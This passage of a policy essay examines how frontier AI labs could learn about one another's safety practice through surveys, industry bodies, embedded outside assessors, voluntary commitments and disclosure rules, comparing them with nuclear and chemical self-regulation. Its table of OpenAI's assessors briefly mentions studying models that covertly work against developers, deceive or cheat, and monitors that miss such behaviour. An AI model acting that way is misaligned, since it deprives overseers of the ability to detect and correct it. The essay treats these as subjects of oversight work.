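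The single guess for each lab in the table could hide a wide range of views. Suppose two executives at A both guess 0.2, and three members of its safety staff guess 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, as in the table, but neither executive holds that view. The safety staff are nearly right on average, while the executives are off by 0.4. A already has the information it needs, and a conversation inside the company might correct the error with less effort than a survey of the industry. A researcher should publish the spread of guesses and, where anonymity allows, separate the people who decide on releases from everyone else.

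Results from a small survey at one lab also call for caution. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic cited a survey about the use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

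Researchers could check lab staff's calibration by asking them questions about the written standard whose answers are public. For example, they could ask how many of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison set capability thresholds or gave conditions for halting development. Such a pilot would measure misperception of the written standard directly, without requiring labs to disclose anything, and would show whose guesses about private practice deserve more weight.

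## Making practice visible: the record of industry bodies, assessors and disclosure

A survey can show what labs do and what they believe about one another at one moment. An institution that inspects labs or collects their reports could keep those beliefs accurate from year to year, but most would only partly succeed. Rivals learn nothing from an inspector who reports only to a lab's own board, and little from a public statement that nobody has checked. Even a checked result may not be enough unless it becomes common knowledge.

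### Nuclear and chemical plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged the reputation of every American nuclear operator, and by the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Joseph Rees (1994) named his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one operator's plant could damage the reputation of all the others.

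The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other operators, who see a rival's practice and take what they learn home. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it presents them at a yearly meeting of the operators' chief executives, so each executive sees how every plant did and knows that the others have seen it too.

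The operators' shared insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and INPO can take its complaints to a company's board. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988 it told the owner's board that management's recovery plan was inadequate, and the chief executive soon retired. In this case, peer pressure seems to have worked only after the regulator closed the plant.

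American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. It is unclear how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and government rules tightened over the same years. The inspections also missed damage that built up over several years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel.

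In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American chemical trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and related matters. But they graded their own progress, outside checks were optional, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

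*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked. King and Lenox tracked the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level typical for its size and industry, so a plant did not count as cleaner just because it produced less. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can join for the sake of its reputation without doing the work.

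In later studies, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. The programme may have worked where companies already had a reason to be careful, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution falls mostly on other people.

The most likely explanation for the different records of INPO and Responsible Care is that INPO had inspections and sanctions, while Responsible Care at first had neither. But comparing two industries isn't enough to establish the cause. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers, and regulators often let them pass their costs on to households. AI labs compete for the same customers, as chemical companies do, so they would probably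 find it harder to copy INPO.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into a lab's systems, and worrying capabilities. The agreement's full text is not public.

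A member could learn through the agreement that a new jailbreak works on several companies' models, but not necessarily how long a rival tested its latest model or whether the rival skipped a test it had promised. The forum has announced no inspections or penalties, and outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement. The agreement may therefore improve labs' beliefs about shared dangers without much improving their beliefs about each other's conduct.

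*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the results of their safety evaluations, their accidents and near misses, and their safeguards. They would also describe their auditing and review procedures, including when those procedures failed or staff did not adopt them. Other developers would receive all of this, but details of training and deployment would go only to governments.

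Only developers that contribute reports would receive information about the others. This would mildly penalize a lab that stopped reporting, because it could no longer see what its rivals reported. But unless somebody checked the reports, a lab could keep its access by sending in flattering ones, as a chemical company could once grade itself generously.

### Assessors inside the labs

Embedded assessors could do that checking. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, which makes it one of the clearest public cases of one lab matching another's promise, although the two labs then delivered different things.

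#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* gives the terms. The six METR staff have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it defined beforehand, but it decides whether a passage falls into one.

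Three weeks later, METR produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under the arrangement. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

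Rivals therefore received a conclusion that an outsider had checked, but not most of what they would need to check it themselves. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, conceded to a parliamentary committee on 4 December that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

Even so, rivals learned more from the assessment than from Anthropic. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a rival who read nothing else could have guessed 1.3 as easily as 1.97.

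#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. Their tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
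| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

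Several of these terms limit what a rival can learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public version will cover only released models. The public version will therefore leave out how OpenAI treats its unreleased models, which rivals can't otherwise see. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

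Critics objected that this was not what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

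A lab that took Altman's September promise as a description of what OpenAI did would have overestimated its practice by November. The lab could correct the mistake because the assessors published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits as essential to the project. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal. Without the right to explain its limits, a rival that found no criticism of OpenAI's monitoring in a report could not tell whether the monitoring was good or Apollo was not allowed to discuss it.

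#### Who pays, and who compares

An assessor that depends on a lab may go easy on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, it shares a building with some lab employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and admits that this is not ideal. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. METR's November assessment is mild evidence of independence, since it made Anthropic's public wording look evasive. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, so they hardly tested the relationship.

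Reports on single labs are also hard to compare, which Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face attributed in October partly to evaluators' inconsistent methods. The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to INPO's inspections. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which facts it could disclose, one public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated.

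Measuring misperception would require one assessor to ask several labs the same questions, as METR did. But the companies took part voluntarily and controlled what was published, and no chief executive had to be present while METR showed their company's poor rating to the others.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the commitment's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress reports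 on the controls.

The companies signed the agreement publicly, so each knows what the others promised, and they all know that this knowledge is shared. Compliance is less certain. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The agreement resembles Responsible Care in its early years, except that it includes outside audits from the start.

Those audits are not yet substantial. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four goals of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The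 auditors are therefore due to be hired before the standards they might be expected to audit against are due.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. She has an obvious interest in the answer because she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. But "independent audit", like "external testing", can cover very different practices, so companies could easily misread one another's announcements.

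Commentators disagree about whether voluntary commitments are a beginning or a substitute for stronger measures. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the agreement in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. In terms of the threshold model, Pascal thinks the problem is the companies' payoffs, which a shared promise does little to change.

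### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a permanent body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Amodei's September call. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

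The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. That would answer Desai's question, and a common definition of an audit would make the labs' announcements comparable. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan does not yet set out any enforcement powers.

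The labs modeled the new authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. But a lab that left the new authority could apparently carry on as before. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support within the administration.

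Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea. INPO's history partly supports their criticism, since a regulator and an insurer backed its ratings. But even a weak authority that fined nobody could give each lab a better estimate of *s* by publishing which members had reported their incidents and which had used a certified auditor.

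### Listing every change to a framework

Labs could make changes to the written standard visible without any new institution. When a lab revised its safety framework, it would publish a list of every commitment it had added, altered or removed, with the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and whether it tightened or loosened the commitment. Microsoft, for instance, would have had to list its switch from six-monthly to yearly reviews as a loosening.

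Zhu found that labs failed to identify between 30% and 64% of their material changes, which suggests that such lists would add a lot of information. Anyone with both versions could easily check a list for omissions, provided labs kept the old versions online and stopped replacing files under the same label. If a change made a promise stricter in one respect and looser in another, two entries would be clearer than an overall verdict. California's law already requires a published justification for material changes, but a general justification can leave out individual promises.

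The lists would not show whether a lab keeps its promises. They could also discourage labs from making specific ones. A lab that had committed to outside tests of at least 20 business days would have to report a cut to 15, but a lab that had committed to tests "as appropriate" could make the same cut without reporting it. Readers would therefore need to consider a short list of changes alongside the lab's original commitments.

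### Objections

#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but courts have punished companies for exchanging it in ways that stabilised prices or limited supply. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the hazard. Courts could apply the same reasoning to an agreement between labs to hold back their next models until spring, and the president's approval would not by itself exempt the labs.

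Most of what a lab needs to know about its rivals' safety practice is less commercially sensitive than a release date. For example, the number of days testers had with a model already on sale reveals little about future prices or products. Until 2023, federal antitrust guidance for the healthcare industry said that the agencies would not normally challenge a survey if an outside party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. A survey of the Joint Commitment's six signatories could have met those conditions, since each lab would account for 17% of a figure if all were weighted equally, but a survey of only the three labs behind the Standards Authority would have had too few contributors. The agencies have since withdrawn the guidance, so it no longer protects anyone, but such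 a survey would still carry less legal risk than a private conversation between executives.

Publishing the results would also help, since customers as well as competitors could then use them. An INPO-style meeting, where only chief executives see the ratings, would be harder to defend in an industry whose members compete. Its secrecy creates a conflict with competition law, because a closed meeting that protects confidential information can also look like collusion.

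#### Smaller and open-weight developers

Large labs can handle outside assessments that would overwhelm a small one. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, which comes to 24 person-months, not counting the time of the OpenAI staff who answer its questions. A company with 60 employees that hosted the same team would have one assessor for every ten employees. If a body founded by three of the largest labs required this of any lab that wanted to be considered responsible, it would confirm the suspicion of Cohere's Aidan Gomez that safety can serve as a cover for a cartel.

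Developers that publish their models' weights can't monitor how people use a published model or withdraw it after an accident, so a standard based on such controls would exclude them however carefully they tested. They are easier to assess in one respect, though, because anyone can download the weights. Solaiman notes that reproducing a test may require the weights, and almost nobody can get those from Anthropic or OpenAI.

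A standard could allow for both differences by tying the depth of an assessment to what a model can do, and by accepting public replication instead of an embedded team when the weights are open. Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, could spread the cost. None of this helps if the small companies have no say in the terms. It also doesn't resolve the danger of releasing some models openly. Developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, so a strict rule against releasing one that can help build a weapon might be right, even though it burdens open-weight developers most.

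#### Security

Disclosure can help attackers. If a lab reports that it does not monitor a particular kind of test, a thief learns where to look. Disclosure can also help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. In the race models, a lab and its rival sometimes both take more risk when the rival knows the lab's capability. Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model may also make it more capable.

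But much of the evidence about practice is harmless to publish. Knowing that an outside team had 25 days to test a lab's last model, or that its board committee met in January, doesn't help anyone break into the lab. INPO's ratings show one way to handle more sensitive evidence. Each plant gets a number from 1 to 5, which reveals how an inspector judged it without revealing where its weaknesses are. People who can't check a rating have to trust the inspector, so it matters that Anthropic alone decides whether its redactions fit the agreed categories. At OpenAI, Transluce can at least take a dispute about redactions to the board's safety committee, though rivals would find an arbiter outside the company more convincing.

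### When the truth would lower the standard

Accurate information might also show that compliance is poor. In the assurance game with a gain of 5*q* − 3, a lab keeps a practice if it believes at least 60% of its rivals do. Suppose that three of six labs are careful and hire thorough auditors, while the other three hire lenient ones. The careful labs believe four of their five rivals are careful too (*b* = 0.8), so each expects to gain 1. In fact only two are (*s* = 0.4), so the misperception is +0.4 and the real gain is −1. The labs with lenient auditors are pessimists who believe only two of their five rivals are careful, when three are.

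Then an honest assessor publishes the truth. The three careful labs learn that being careful leaves them worse off, so they all switch to lenient auditors. The lenient labs learn that the share is 0.6, where switching would gain them nothing, so they keep their auditors. No lab now has a thorough audit, even though all of them have accurate beliefs.

A slightly different starting point reverses the outcome, as does a liability rule that imposes an extra penalty of 1.5 on a lab for a lenient audit (last row of the table).

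| Before publication | Gain for a careful lab that learns the truth | Gain for a lenient lab that learns the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three careful labs | 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1 | 5 × 0.6 − 3 = 0 | None is careful |
| Four careful labs | 5 × 0.6 − 3 = 0 | 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1 | All six are careful |
| Three careful labs, with the penalty | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | All six are careful |

If the assessor checked the labs first and published only when at least four were careful, the policy would work at most once. As soon as the labs understood it, they would take silence to mean that three or fewer were careful, and the careful ones would stop taking care, just as if the assessor had published the number. By staying silent, the assessor would also protect a false belief that costs the three careful labs money and could collapse with the next accident, and the public would be relying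 on a standard that half the industry did not keep.

A better approach is to publish the number together with a conditional pledge. Each lab would promise a thorough audit of its next model if at least three of its five rivals made the same promise. In the assurance game, if the others keep their word, a lab risks nothing by signing, because the pledge binds it only when *q* is at least 0.6. If all six sign and comply, each gains 2. Labs would then base their expectations about the next release on the shared pledge rather than on the discouraging figure for past practice.

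Pledges fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where the gain from being careful was 2*q* − 3. Each lab loses 1 by being careful when all the others are, so it would sign and then hire a lenient auditor. To prevent this, the labs would need inspectors who could tell a lenient audit from a thorough one, and a penalty greater than 1. INPO had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator for these purposes. The Joint Commitment will have auditors if the companies meet their December deadline, but it has no stated penalty.

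Publishing companies' records can sometimes penalize them directly. When the American government first released the toxic emissions data in 1989, the companies named in it lost an average of about $4 million each in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton, apparently because the data was worse than investors had expected. A report that three of six labs had hired lenient auditors might likewise drive customers away from those three or prompt a legislature to act, which would give labs more reason to be careful before the careful ones gave up. Much would depend on whether the report named the labs. From an anonymous count, the careful labs would learn that others were lax, but no lab would face pressure to improve, and the careful labs could slacken as thrifty households did.

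The result also depends on which companies a lab counts as rivals. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index signed the Joint Commitment; Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai did not. Suppose all the signatories hire thorough auditors and the other four companies do not. If Anthropic gave equal weight to its eight rivals in the index, half of them would be careful, which is below the threshold, and even accurate reports that every signatory complied fully would not persuade it to continue. If it considered only the other signatories, the share of careful rivals would be 1, and it would have good reason to continue.
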